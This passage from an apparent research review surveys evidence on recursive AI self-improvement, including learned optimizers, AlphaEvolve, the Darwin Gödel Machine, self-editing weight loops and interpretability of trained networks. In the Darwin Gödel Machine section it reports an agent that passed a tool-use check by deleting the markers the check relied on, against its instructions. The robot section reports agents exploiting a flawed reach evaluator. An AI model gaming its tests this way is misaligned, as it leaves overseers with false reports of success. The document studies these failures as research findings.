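A more speculative proposal is that self-improvement stalls because current models lack a good enough description of themselves. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann studied how a machine could build a copy of itself. He thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. His design consisted of a machine that builds and a tape that describes that machine.

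Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that a similar threshold separates lasting self-improvement from the kind that levels off after a few rounds. They consider the critical ability to be introspection, which is a system's ability to simulate its own operation and use the simulation to choose what to change. Kleene's second recursion theorem implies that a program can obtain and use its own complete source code, and they use this result to construct a program that simulates itself and modifies itself accordingly. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement.

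The construction shows that such programs can exist, but it doesn't show that a language model is or could become one. Zhang and colleagues find only "quasi-introspection" in current models, which can sometimes monitor their own reasoning but show no sign of full access to the computation behind it. They present the threshold as a hypothesis based on a structural analogy with von Neumann's machines and have no numerical measure of how close a model is to the threshold.

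The analogy is weakest at the step from copying to understanding. Von Neumann's machine needs a description that it can copy and follow, and an AI agent with access to its weights file and training code already has one. It can copy the weights exactly and use the code to train a successor. The claim that it must also simulate itself to improve that successor is a separate one, and the record of human engineers counts against it. Zhang and colleagues treat model collapse as a separate problem that would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself, so crossing the threshold would not remove the need for outside information.

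## Whether trained and evolved search can improve search itself

The no-free-lunch theorem leaves open whether the space of learning algorithms has regularities that a search program can use. Researchers can test this by running a search over learning algorithms and checking whether the ones it finds beat randomly chosen ones and still work on new problems. Recursive self-improvement also requires the algorithms found to improve the next search, which is harder to achieve.

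### Evolving programs from scratch

Yampolskiy reviewed the record of blind evolution in a 2018 paper, *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* Evolutionary algorithms had already designed useful antennas and circuits, but he found no case in which one had produced nontrivial software from scratch without human help. He considered several explanations and concluded that the task needs far more computation than anyone has. If each line can hold any of 50 instructions, there are about $10^{34}$ possible programs of just 20 lines.

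In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google introduced AutoML-Zero, which evolves short machine-learning programs. Each program has one part that sets up its memory, one that makes a prediction and one that updates the memory using the correct answer. The programs start out empty, and every line added is a basic mathematical operation, such as multiplying two vectors. The search repeatedly picks a few programs at random, copies the best of them with a small random change, and deletes the oldest program in the population.

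The search rediscovered linear regression and then small neural networks trained by gradient descent, although nothing in the instructions refers to neural networks or gradients. On simplified image tasks, it also used techniques that people had invented, such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights over time. The best program classified 84% of test images correctly, compared with 82% for a hand-designed two-layer network.

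Acceptable programs could be as rare as one in a trillion, and evolution's advantage over random sampling grew as the tasks got harder. A partly successful program was a better starting point than a random one, so this space has the regularity that evolution relies on. But the search was feasible only because each test took so little computing time. A computer that tests 10,000 programs a second can try a trillion in about three years, and many computers can share the work. At an hour per test, a trillion tests would take more than 100 million years of computer time. The evolved programs also did not improve the random mutation that had produced them.

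### Networks that compute the weight updates

Most engineers train networks with Adam, a hand-designed refinement of gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's slope and of the slope's square, and uses them to set the size of each step. Adam and its variant AdamW have dominated deep learning for nearly a decade, according to *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025).

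A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small network. In a standard design, which Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, use as one of their starting points, the network receives the slope and its running averages for one weight and returns two numbers, $d$ and $m$. The weight then changes according to

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m},$$

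where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are small constants. The sign of $d$ gives the direction of the step, and $m$ makes the step larger or smaller. The same small network handles every weight in turn, so it can train models of any size.

To train the optimizer itself, an outer search lets it train many small models and measures how well they turn out. Calculating slopes backwards through thousands of training steps is unstable, so researchers usually estimate them by trial. If $\phi$ stands for the optimizer's own weights and $L$ for the error of the models it trains, the estimate is

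$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\epsilon_i\left[L(\phi+\epsilon_i)-L(\phi-\epsilon_i)\right],$$

where the $\epsilon_i$ are $P$ random nudges of typical size $\sigma$. Suppose that raising a single number by 0.1 gives an error of 1.9, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 2.1. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the estimated slope is −1, so the outer search raises the number. This method mixes the two kinds of search. The nudges are random, as in evolution, but the search averages their effects into a slope instead of keeping the winner. Every value of $L$ costs at least part of a training run, so Byrnes's objection that outer searches are slow applies here unless the training tasks are small.

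### Optimizers that train optimizers

Training an optimizer is an optimization problem, so a learned optimizer might be able to do it. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Luke Metz's group at Google used a trained learned optimizer to train new ones from scratch, and likened this to a compiler that can compile its own source code. But they had used a hand-designed optimizer to train the first one. *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for a hand-designed optimizer.

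"Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers" started with ten learned optimizers whose weights were random and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of the ten on 100 tasks and kept the better one and the optimizer that had been training it. Half the time it then assigned a different trainer at random. At first the optimizers either diverged or learned slowly, because their trainers were just as bad. After several days they matched Adam when Adam used one step size for all tasks. Training then sped up because better optimizers were doing it, and the population eventually beat Adam even when Adam's step size was tuned separately for each task.

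This is a real, if narrow, case of recursive self-improvement in trained networks, because each gain went straight into producing the next one. The run used 500,000 processor cores for ten days, equivalent to about 13,700 years on a single core. The 100 tasks came from the same collection that the optimizers had trained on, so the result doesn't show how they would do on tasks outside it. Metz and colleagues report no matching run with Adam as the trainer, so it is unclear how much the feedback added. People had also set the network design, the tasks and the rule for choosing winners.

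The group then scaled up with *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), which used about 4,000 months of computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips, to train one general-purpose optimizer. The optimizer trained models faster than Adam with a tuned step size on all 83 small test tasks, and more than four times faster on about half of them.

They also tested whether VeLO could train a new optimizer with the same design as itself. Training quickly diverged, though VeLO made steady progress on the simpler 2020 design that was the basis of the self-training experiment. VeLO was better at training networks than its predecessors, but it was apparently also harder to train, and the improvement did not make up for the added difficulty. In Burtsev's terms, this would be a reproduction number below 1. The runs were too expensive to repeat carefully, so a single failure is weak evidence, but Metz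 and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach".

VeLO's other weaknesses also appeared on tasks that differed from its training. It fell behind hand-designed optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights, was unstable on a language model with 8 billion, and performed worse on runs approaching 200,000 steps.

An independent test was less favourable still. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers, left at their default settings, on four larger tasks. VeLO did not consistently beat them and was not faster. Users must tell VeLO in advance how many steps the run will last, and its results depended heavily on the number they gave, although its developers had said it needed no tuning. With the full number, VeLO reached the training target on a molecular-graph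 task but ran out of time on an ad-click prediction task. With three-quarters of that number, the results were reversed.

### Cheaper optimizers with more human design

Learned optimizers have since come to take much less computation to train. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained one in 4.5 hours on a graphics processor, using four sets of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. It remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times as large as the tasks it was trained on. On a model with 124 million weights, its best version reached an error of 3.3559, effectively tied with the 3.3564 reached by Muon, one of the strongest hand-designed optimizers.

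An update rule learned on thumbnail images would not carry over to language unless training problems had a lot of structure in common. Its transfer is therefore better evidence of a search regularity than VeLO's results on tasks similar to those it was trained on. But people supplied much of what made the rule carry over. Earlier optimizers also learned how the step size should change during a run, and Moudgil and colleagues blame this for those optimizers' failures on large models. Celo2 leaves the step size to the user, rescales the network's output, uses a processing step from Muon and applies AdamW to some of the weights. Randomly rescaling the training tasks, also a human idea, cut the error on a small language model from 4.42 to 3.81 by itself.

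Huang and colleagues improved on Celo2 in July 2026. Their method often restarts training from late stages of earlier runs, where learned optimizers tend to fail. It also trains the optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one at first, then gradually shifts to rewarding low error. The best version beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but lost to Muon at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that learned optimizers still carry over less well between model sizes than the best hand-designed ones.

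Their best optimizer first learned from Muon, and its outer training used AdamW. So learned optimizers are now roughly as good as hand-designed ones on modest models, but the progress since 2022 has come mainly from people redesigning them, with little contribution from the self-training loop of 2021.

Another result hints, more weakly, at a regularity. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) found that learned optimizers behave quite differently from Adam but share some features with the optimizer Lion. Google researchers had found Lion by evolving short programs, starting from AdamW. Two very different searches seem to have arrived at similar rules, although both used many of the same ingredients, such as running averages of the slope.

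### Machine-discovered rules for reinforcement learning

The strongest result so far comes from reinforcement learning, where a rule turns an agent's actions and rewards into changes to its network. People have traditionally written this rule by hand, usually around a prediction of future reward. In December 2025, Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on a system that discovers the rule.

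Each agent in this system outputs its choice of action, some standard predictions and other predictions with no predefined meaning. A second network, the meta-network, reads a stretch of the agent's outputs and rewards and produces a target for each output. The agent then adjusts its weights to move its outputs towards these targets, so the meta-network serves as the learning rule. An outer search works out how small changes to the meta-network would affect the rewards that agents earn after several such updates, and adjusts the meta-network to increase those rewards across a population of agents playing many different games.

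The unspecified predictions turned out to be useful. According to Google DeepMind's *disco rl* project page, they anticipated events such as large rewards and changes in how random the agent's choices would be, though people had not told the system to predict either.

The first rule, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games. It scored 13.86 on them, which *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) describes as better than earlier hand-designed rules. The score averages the middle half of results, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. Programs often score far above 1 on these games, so comparing Disco57 with other rules is more informative than comparing it with people. Disco57 also worked on games not used in its discovery, including ProcGen (which has randomly generated levels), the survival game Crafter and the dungeon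 game NetHack. A second rule, Disco103, was discovered using a more varied set of environments and was stronger.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already reported that a learning rule discovered using only toy environments transferred to Atari, with "non-trivial" performance. Five years later, with more computation and harder environments, a discovered rule beat the hand-designed ones. This supports Clune's expectation that learned rules would eventually overtake those that people write, at least in simulated games, where scores are immediate and new experience is unlimited.

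It does not yet show search improving itself, because hand-written rules, not the discovered rule, adjusted the meta-network throughout. It is also unclear whether this is the best way to find such rules. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a severe lack of comparisons between methods.

### Evolution guided by a language model

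All these searches vary numbers or make random edits. A language model can instead read a program and propose a sensible change. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this approach to find new mathematics by evolving short Python functions that construct mathematical objects. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends the method to whole files of code in any language.

A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts that it may change and supplies an evaluator that runs the program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats these steps:

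1. It builds a prompt from the problem description and a selection of earlier programs with their scores.
2. A Gemini language model proposes a change, usually as a list of passages to replace. A fast model supplies many proposals, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program, often starting with easy tests so that bad candidates fail early.
4. The program and its scores go into an archive that keeps varied candidates as well as the best one, much as Clune recommends.

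DeepMind tested what each part of its system contributes on two mathematical problems: multiplying matrices quickly and finding how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere. The system did much worse when it kept changing the original program instead of building on earlier results. It also did worse when the prompt left out background information, when it could change only a single function, and when it used only a small language model. The language model's knowledge was therefore not enough without selection, which worked less well with a weaker model.

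On a set of about 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that lets Google's data centres use 0.7% of their total computing capacity that would otherwise be wasted. More recently, DeepMind has applied it to learning algorithms. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how AlphaEvolve found a new method for learning to play games with hidden information, such as poker. The method adjusts the weight of past results according to their volatility, and it beat the best existing methods.

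### What remains of the objection to blind search

Variation no longer has to be blind, at least for program code. A language model can rewrite two functions together or reorganize a program to make later edits easier. Gradient descent has therefore produced models that can make the kinds of changes Yudkowsky said were missing from evolution.

Better models also seem to make the search more efficient. FunSearch typically needed millions of proposals from a small model, while AlphaEvolve can work with thousands from much stronger ones. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the stronger models may not explain all of the improvement.

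The evaluator is still a serious constraint. When Zhou and colleagues classify self-improvement methods, they separate the choice of who writes a change from the choice of what feedback determines whether to keep it. Language models have greatly improved the proposed changes, but AlphaEvolve still depends on people to supply an automatic test for each problem. Such a test is easy to supply for code that multiplies matrices, because a computer can check the answers and time the run, but much harder for changes meant to make an AI better at research.

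The weights of the model that proposes the changes also usually stay fixed during a search, although its prompts improve as the archive fills with better programs. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is weak self-improvement.

AlphaEvolve can improve Gemini, the model that proposes its programs, in one way, by speeding up Gemini's training. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in a kernel (a low-level routine that runs on the chip) used in that training. The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took only about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved. If Google used the 1% saving for extra computation, a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05 would predict a 0.05% lower error for the next model. DeepMind's researchers described the gains as moderate and said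 that each cycle of improvement takes months.

A more direct approach is to train the proposer on the results of the search. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, does this for machine-learning engineering. The team built 5,758 tasks with automatic tests, then trained a language model on programs and revisions that had run and scored well. The training covered the four operations the search uses: drafting a program, improving it, fixing it and combining two programs.

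With the search program and computing budget held fixed, the trained model raised the average rate of medal-winning results on a set of machine-learning competitions from 39% to 61%. On a separate set of scientific tasks, it raised the share of results that matched the best published ones from 50% to 70%. These are the developers' own figures, but the comparison isolates the effect of the proposer better than the comparison between FunSearch and AlphaEvolve does. It shows that a trained network can learn from earlier changes to propose better ones.

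The developers call this a step toward recursive self-improvement, but they report only one generation of training. Showing a gain per cycle would require at least two generations, with the improved model producing the experience used to train the next model.

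## Whether self-modifying agents keep improving or level off

*Frontis-MA1* reports a similar result with a second base model, whose rate of medal-winning results rose from 35% to 53%, so the gain probably isn't specific to one model.

To test for recursion, researchers have to let each changed system make the next change, over many rounds. In the best-known experiments, an agent rewrites its scaffold while its weights stay frozen, because new code is ready to test within minutes.

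### The Self-Taught Optimizer and the equal-budget test

An early experiment used a program called an improver. It takes another program and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the best one it finds. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, pointed out that the improver is itself a program, so it can work on its own code:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat u,\, I_{t-1},\, L).$$

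Here $I_t$ is the improver after round $t$, $L$ is the language model, and $\hat u$ scores an improver by how much it improves programs for other tasks. Only the improver's code could change, not the model's weights, the tasks or the scoring.

The rewritten improver beat the original with GPT-4 as the language model, but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. This makes sense because the first round helps only if the model can write a better improver than the one people gave it. The loop therefore depended on the language model, which it could not change. Models have become much stronger since 2023, so GPT-3.5's failure is weak evidence about what current ones can do.

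Zelikman and colleagues also ran a control that most later experiments lack. An agent's scores can keep rising because a fixed search method has had more tries. Researchers rule this out by giving the original improver and the improved one identical copies of the same system and the same budget, and comparing what each produces. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls this a swap test.

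Their example shows why rising scores do not prove that improvers are getting better. Suppose systems A and B both score zero, and any improver can add 0.1 to A or 0.8 to B. If the original improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally good. An improver can also get better while its gains shrink, because the system it works on is already close to the maximum score.

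### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs with tests on programming tasks. Their run started with a single coding agent, which consisted of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with frozen weights, and a simple scaffold. The scaffold had one tool for running commands and another that could view or replace only whole files.

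In each round, the system first picks a parent from an archive of agents. The selection rule favours agents with high scores and few offspring, so an agent that scores 30% and has no offspring may be picked before one that scores 40% and has four. Every agent always has some chance of being picked. The parent reads the logs of its test runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.

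The new agent then attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt 200 in total. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. This mattered because the final agent's line of descent included two drops in score, at rounds 4 and 56.

The starting agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. It could view selected lines of a file and replace short passages. It also made several attempts at a task and used another model call to choose the best. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14% to 38%.

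Some of the Polyglot gain was luck. The run used only 50 tasks, and on the full benchmark the final agent scored 31%, so almost a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Picking the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the real improvement. Chen and colleagues calculate that if 99 proposals are all exactly as good as the original, a loop that accepts every new high score will still accept about four of them.

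Luck can't explain the SWE-bench result, though. When an agent solves 20% of tasks, its score on a 60-task test has a random error of about 5 points. If none of the 80 new agents had been better than the first, the best score among them would have been about 12 points too high on average, but the gain was 30 points.

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the starting agent made all the edits, even after the process had produced agents that coded better. Scores rose early on, but the gains soon tapered off. The other control kept no archive and edited the latest working version each round, so one bad edit made further progress harder. The full system beat both controls on both benchmarks.

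The control with a fixed editor is the main evidence for recursion here, since it shows that letting the editor change helped over a whole run. But it doesn't directly test whether a late agent edits better than the original, because the two runs soon contained different agents, and a late agent and the original never edited the same code with the same budget.

The improvements also worked with other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent scored 19%, so the run had apparently produced better ways to use language models in general. But changing only the scaffold has limits, since switching to a model with better weights added 9.5 points to the final agent's score without another round of self-modification.

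The loop could not change the weights, the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in model fees. The best score kept rising over the run, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether more rounds would have raised it further.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent better at coding will also be better at improving itself, which is plausible because editing its own scaffold is a coding task. But fixing a bug that somebody has described takes different skills from deciding what a coding agent lacks, and an agent's own score can be a poor predictor of how well its descendants do.

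The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. Its name comes from the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the score "clade-level metaproductivity". Suppose one agent scores 45% but its descendants average 40%, while another scores 38% but its descendants average 48%. The Darwin machine would tend to favour the first as a parent, and the Huxley machine would favour the second.

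This measure is closer to what recursive self-improvement requires, but it doesn't separate an agent's skill at making changes from the quality of its own code. Descendants inherit that code, so they may do well because they started from a good design. A swap test controls for this by giving both improvers the same starting code.

There is also some evidence that the resulting agents can be too specialized. Chen and colleagues used the Huxley machine as a baseline for their rival system, the Mendel Gödel Machine. They report that the scaffold the Huxley machine evolved scored 3.4 points lower than the starting scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark not used in the search. The Mendel machine's own scaffold improved from 51% to 93% on the 60 tasks used to evolve it, but gained only 10 points on SWE-bench Pro. The comparison needs an independent repeat because Chen and colleagues developed one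 of the two systems.

### Letting the evaluator change

A fixed test can also reward the wrong change. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent scored well without solving the problem by removing the markers that the check relied on, against its instructions. The researchers could trace this because the archive recorded every change to the code.

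One response is to improve the evaluator along with the agents. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob et al., 2026) divides a run into epochs and lets the evaluator change only between them, so all the agents in an epoch face the same test. Otherwise, a rising score might mean only that the test had become easier. A new evaluator replaces the old one only if it agrees well enough with a fixed reference, such as human judgements.

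Coding agents evolved this way beat a baseline derived from the Huxley machine on both coding benchmarks. The method also extends the search to papers and mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which no simple program can grade. With the same budget, runs with evolving evaluators did better than runs with frozen ones.

The evolved agent's apparent lead on proofs depended on including the system's own evolved grader in the panel that scored the final proofs. Chen and colleagues report that without this grader, the agent scored 4.03, against 4.08 for a human-engineered system. A grader that evolves alongside an agent can come to miss the same errors the agent does, and the checks between epochs evidently did not fully correct this.

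### Loops that change the weights

SEAL, a 2025 system, changes the model's own weights. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the model writes training material or instructions for an update, and a training program uses these to fine-tune it. The updated model then attempts some tasks, and its performance serves as the reward for what it wrote. For example, a model might read an article, write out the article's implications and train on them. If it could then answer questions about the article without seeing it, reinforcement learning would make it more likely to write similar material.

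SEAL can therefore improve both the model's knowledge and its ability to generate useful training material for itself. In the notation of Pu and colleagues, it changes $h$ and part of $B$, but $U$, the reinforcement learning procedure that revises them, stays fixed. SEAL also needs outside information, because the reward comes from tasks with known answers. Evaluating each piece of training material requires a round of fine-tuning and testing.

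ECG-RSI, which revises its own procedures for producing training data, gives a clearer picture of how gains change from round to round. The error rate on the data that guided its changes fell from 40% to 21% over three rounds. Chen and colleagues also report its average gains on seven outside benchmarks:

| Round | Gain in points | Gain per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.07 | |
| 2 | 3.01 | 0.23 |
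| 3 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

A ratio this low means improvement had nearly stopped, and scores on three of the seven benchmarks fell in the last round. DataFoundry, another system in the audit, did best after two rounds, and a third round lowered its score on finance tasks from 66 to 58. These are short runs of two systems, and a ceiling on the benchmarks may explain some of the slowdown. Still, both levelled off far sooner than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrote only its scaffold.

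### A kitchen robot that stayed stuck

Software is well suited to self-improvement because tests are easy to run and a failed test often shows what went wrong. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) ran a similar loop on a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds over several weeks. The robot had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps. Coding agents built on OpenAI models could rewrite the robot's programs and skills, and could install other models to help it see, grasp and plan. Only people could change the harness, which consisted of the evaluators, acceptance tests, memory and description of the robot's hardware.

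The early rounds were promising, but the robot never completed the task. The bottles started outside the cameras' view, which the agents' instructions did not mention. Once the evaluator correctly reported that the target was not visible, the agents asked for a model that chooses where to look, found a bug in it and built a working search skill. Later changes also passed their tests, but the robot kept failing at the same points over the last twenty rounds. In three of the four test scenes it could not find the top shelf, and in the fourth it could not grasp the object.

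The robot's vision models could detect shelves but could not tell which one was at the top. The agents tried to make up for this by adding geometric rules, until the skill had 33 adjustable thresholds in about 3,000 lines of code, and it still failed from some viewpoints. A model trained on both images and text picked the right shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried. The coding agents ran on this kind of model themselves and had seen pictures of the failures, but they could pass on what they saw only by writing code. They looked for such a model only after a person suggested it, and the robot never called the ones they installed.

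The length of the task made progress harder still. If $p_i$ is the chance that step $i$ works once the robot has reached it, an improvement of $\Delta p_j$ in step $j$ raises the chance of finishing by

$$\Delta S = \Big(\prod_{i<j} p_i\Big)\,\Delta p_j\,\Big(\prod_{i>j} p_i\Big).$$

If each of the fifteen steps works half the time, raising the fifth step's success rate from 50% to 90% improves the chance of finishing from about 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 18,000, a difference no practical test would detect. Only one trial in 16 reaches the fifth step, so there is also little evidence about how to improve it. Almost all the accepted changes were to perception, which comes first.

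Faults in the harness misdirected much of the remaining effort. For much of the run, the evaluator counted an object as within reach if it lay inside a sphere around the arm. The agents learned to park the robot so that the object was on the sphere's surface, where the arm could not grasp it. The memory also recorded some requests for new models as failed attempts, although nobody had acted on them, and this discouraged the agents from asking again. People made 113 repairs to the harness, about two for every change to the robot that passed its tests.

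Wang concludes that the agents were rarely what limited progress, and more reasoning effort made no visible difference. But this was one run without repeats or controls, so a better agent might have succeeded. The result also may not apply to other robot systems. Wang cites ENPIRE, in which coding agents reached near-perfect success on dexterous tasks with real robots, helped by automatic resets and checks.

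The agents sometimes declined to change a skill because they thought the problem was elsewhere, and when they blamed the harness, they were often right. Letting them repair the harness might have saved people a lot of work, but it would also have let them pass by weakening the test, as the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

### How often researchers test for recursion

Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies that built and tested an improvement loop, including 90 that described their system as recursive self-improvement. Of those 90, 60% tested the result on tasks that were not used to choose the changes. Only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the outcome each time, so for most of these systems it is unclear whether a second run would do as well as the first.

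The claim that matters most for recursion, that a system has made a better improver, has the least evidence. Of the 26 studies that made this claim, 23 reported some relevant comparison, but only 4 gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting point and budget. Many of the others compared a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run, as Zhang and colleagues did.

An AI assistant did most of the audit's coding. In a random sample, it disagreed with a human coder on about a fifth of the entries, and a third reader nearly always sided with the human. For the sample's self-described recursive studies, the corrected figures were 45% for independent tests and 14% for repeated runs, so the audit's main figures are probably too high. The count of 4 out of 26 is more reliable because it comes from a separate check of every such comparison.

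The table gives the results of those four swap tests. It also includes AIDE², whose developers ran the test but do not claim a better improver.

| System | Improvers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | Original and self-improved program | Better with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral |
| MetaRSI | Original and updated improver | Gains of 4.9 and 7.2 points |
| Sivia | Initial and learned method for updating a skill | Learned method better |
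| MASS | First and second generation of a model | Second generation better |
| AIDE² | Human-engineered and discovered agent | Inconclusive, with final scores of 0.780 and 0.782 |

These results suggest that a system built on trained networks can sometimes improve its own improver, at least once. In MetaRSI, the updated improver produced a 47% larger gain than the original when both started from the same system. The MASS result is weaker than it looks, because the model that generated the tasks was also one of the two outside judges, and scores on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat.

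Even that doesn't mean MetaRSI's gain per cycle is above 1. In a real loop, the updated improver would start from a system that the original had already improved, where further gains may be harder to find. If they were more than 47% harder to find, the second round would add less than the first. To show that gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over several generations and find that each new improver's advantage kept growing.

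## Whether a trained network can be understood well enough to be redesigned

The agents in those experiments rewrote their scaffolds or trained on new material, but none worked out what its own weights compute. A seed AI would have to do this, and Yudkowsky thought networks were too opaque to allow it. His objection applies to three abilities. Reading a network means finding out what computation it performs. Editing it means making one small, intended change, such as correcting a fact, without disturbing anything else. Redesigning it means replacing its method with a better one, as a seed AI would repeatedly do to itself.

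### Code and data in the same weights

An ordinary chess program might have a file of a million opening positions and a few thousand lines of code that search for good moves. A programmer can rewrite the search code without looking at the file. The original idea of a self-rewriting AI relied on this separation between a method short enough to reason about and a vast body of knowledge that can stay as it is.

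A trained network has no boundary between its procedures and its facts, because the same weights hold both. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons stores 1,000 facts and each fact uses ten neurons. The average neuron then takes part in 100 facts, and if it also belongs to a reasoning procedure, a change to the procedure can damage all of them. So a system cannot improve its method without accounting for everything it has learned. Verifying the change would also be hard, because a proof that the new weights preserve some property would probably be about as complicated as the weights.

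The argument does not apply to changes that preserve what the network computes, such as AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication. Nor does it apply to the training code, which an AI can edit without reading the weights, as a programmer edits source code without reading the compiled program. The argument also relies on the premise that anything mixed is inseparable, but a receiver can separate two radio stations that share the same air by their frequencies, and a similar approach worked for the weights of one small network.

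### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered the whole algorithm of a network that adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37 because 150 − 113 = 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but nearly all the others wrong, so it had only memorized answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the unseen sums right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

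The trained network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network stores the angle's sine and cosine. It then adds the two angles, $\alpha$ for the first number and $\beta$ for the second, with a formula from school trigonometry,

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$

and gives every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. One frequency is not enough, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

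Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made the error much larger, while removing everything except those five reduced the error by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer with the formulas they had worked out increased the error by only 3%.

Nanda and colleagues used the same measurements to track how the network changed during training. For about 8,000 passes, the weights held both the memorized answers and a growing general method. Then a training rule that favours small weights removed the memorized answers. Code and data were mixed in the weights, but they could tell the two apart because the general method used only a few frequencies, while the memorized answers were spread over all of them.

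This network is easy to redesign. A programmer can replace its approximately 227,000 weights with one line of code that adds two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113. But the programmer could have written that line without studying the network, because the task was already known. Nobody has a short formula for what a language model does, and there may not be one.

The work also took much manual effort, and the result does not automatically carry over to other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums, and proposes a single abstract algorithm that covers them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still investigates why gradient descent arrives at these frequencies. A self-improving system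 might therefore have to repeat much of its self-analysis for every successor it trained.

### Circuit tracing in large models

In a language model, a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so looking at neurons one by one explains little. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first. This second network has millions of "features", only a few of which are active at a time, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of how the active features influence one another and the model's next word.

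The imitation is far from exact. The largest imitation of a small test model predicted the same next word as the original about half the time, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. When the researchers study a particular prompt, they add the remaining differences back in as error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each point, so it traces what information moves but doesn't explain why.

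*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct shortcut. The path through Texas was evidence that the model did more than recall a memorized answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. When the model wrote a poem, features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line that ended with that word.

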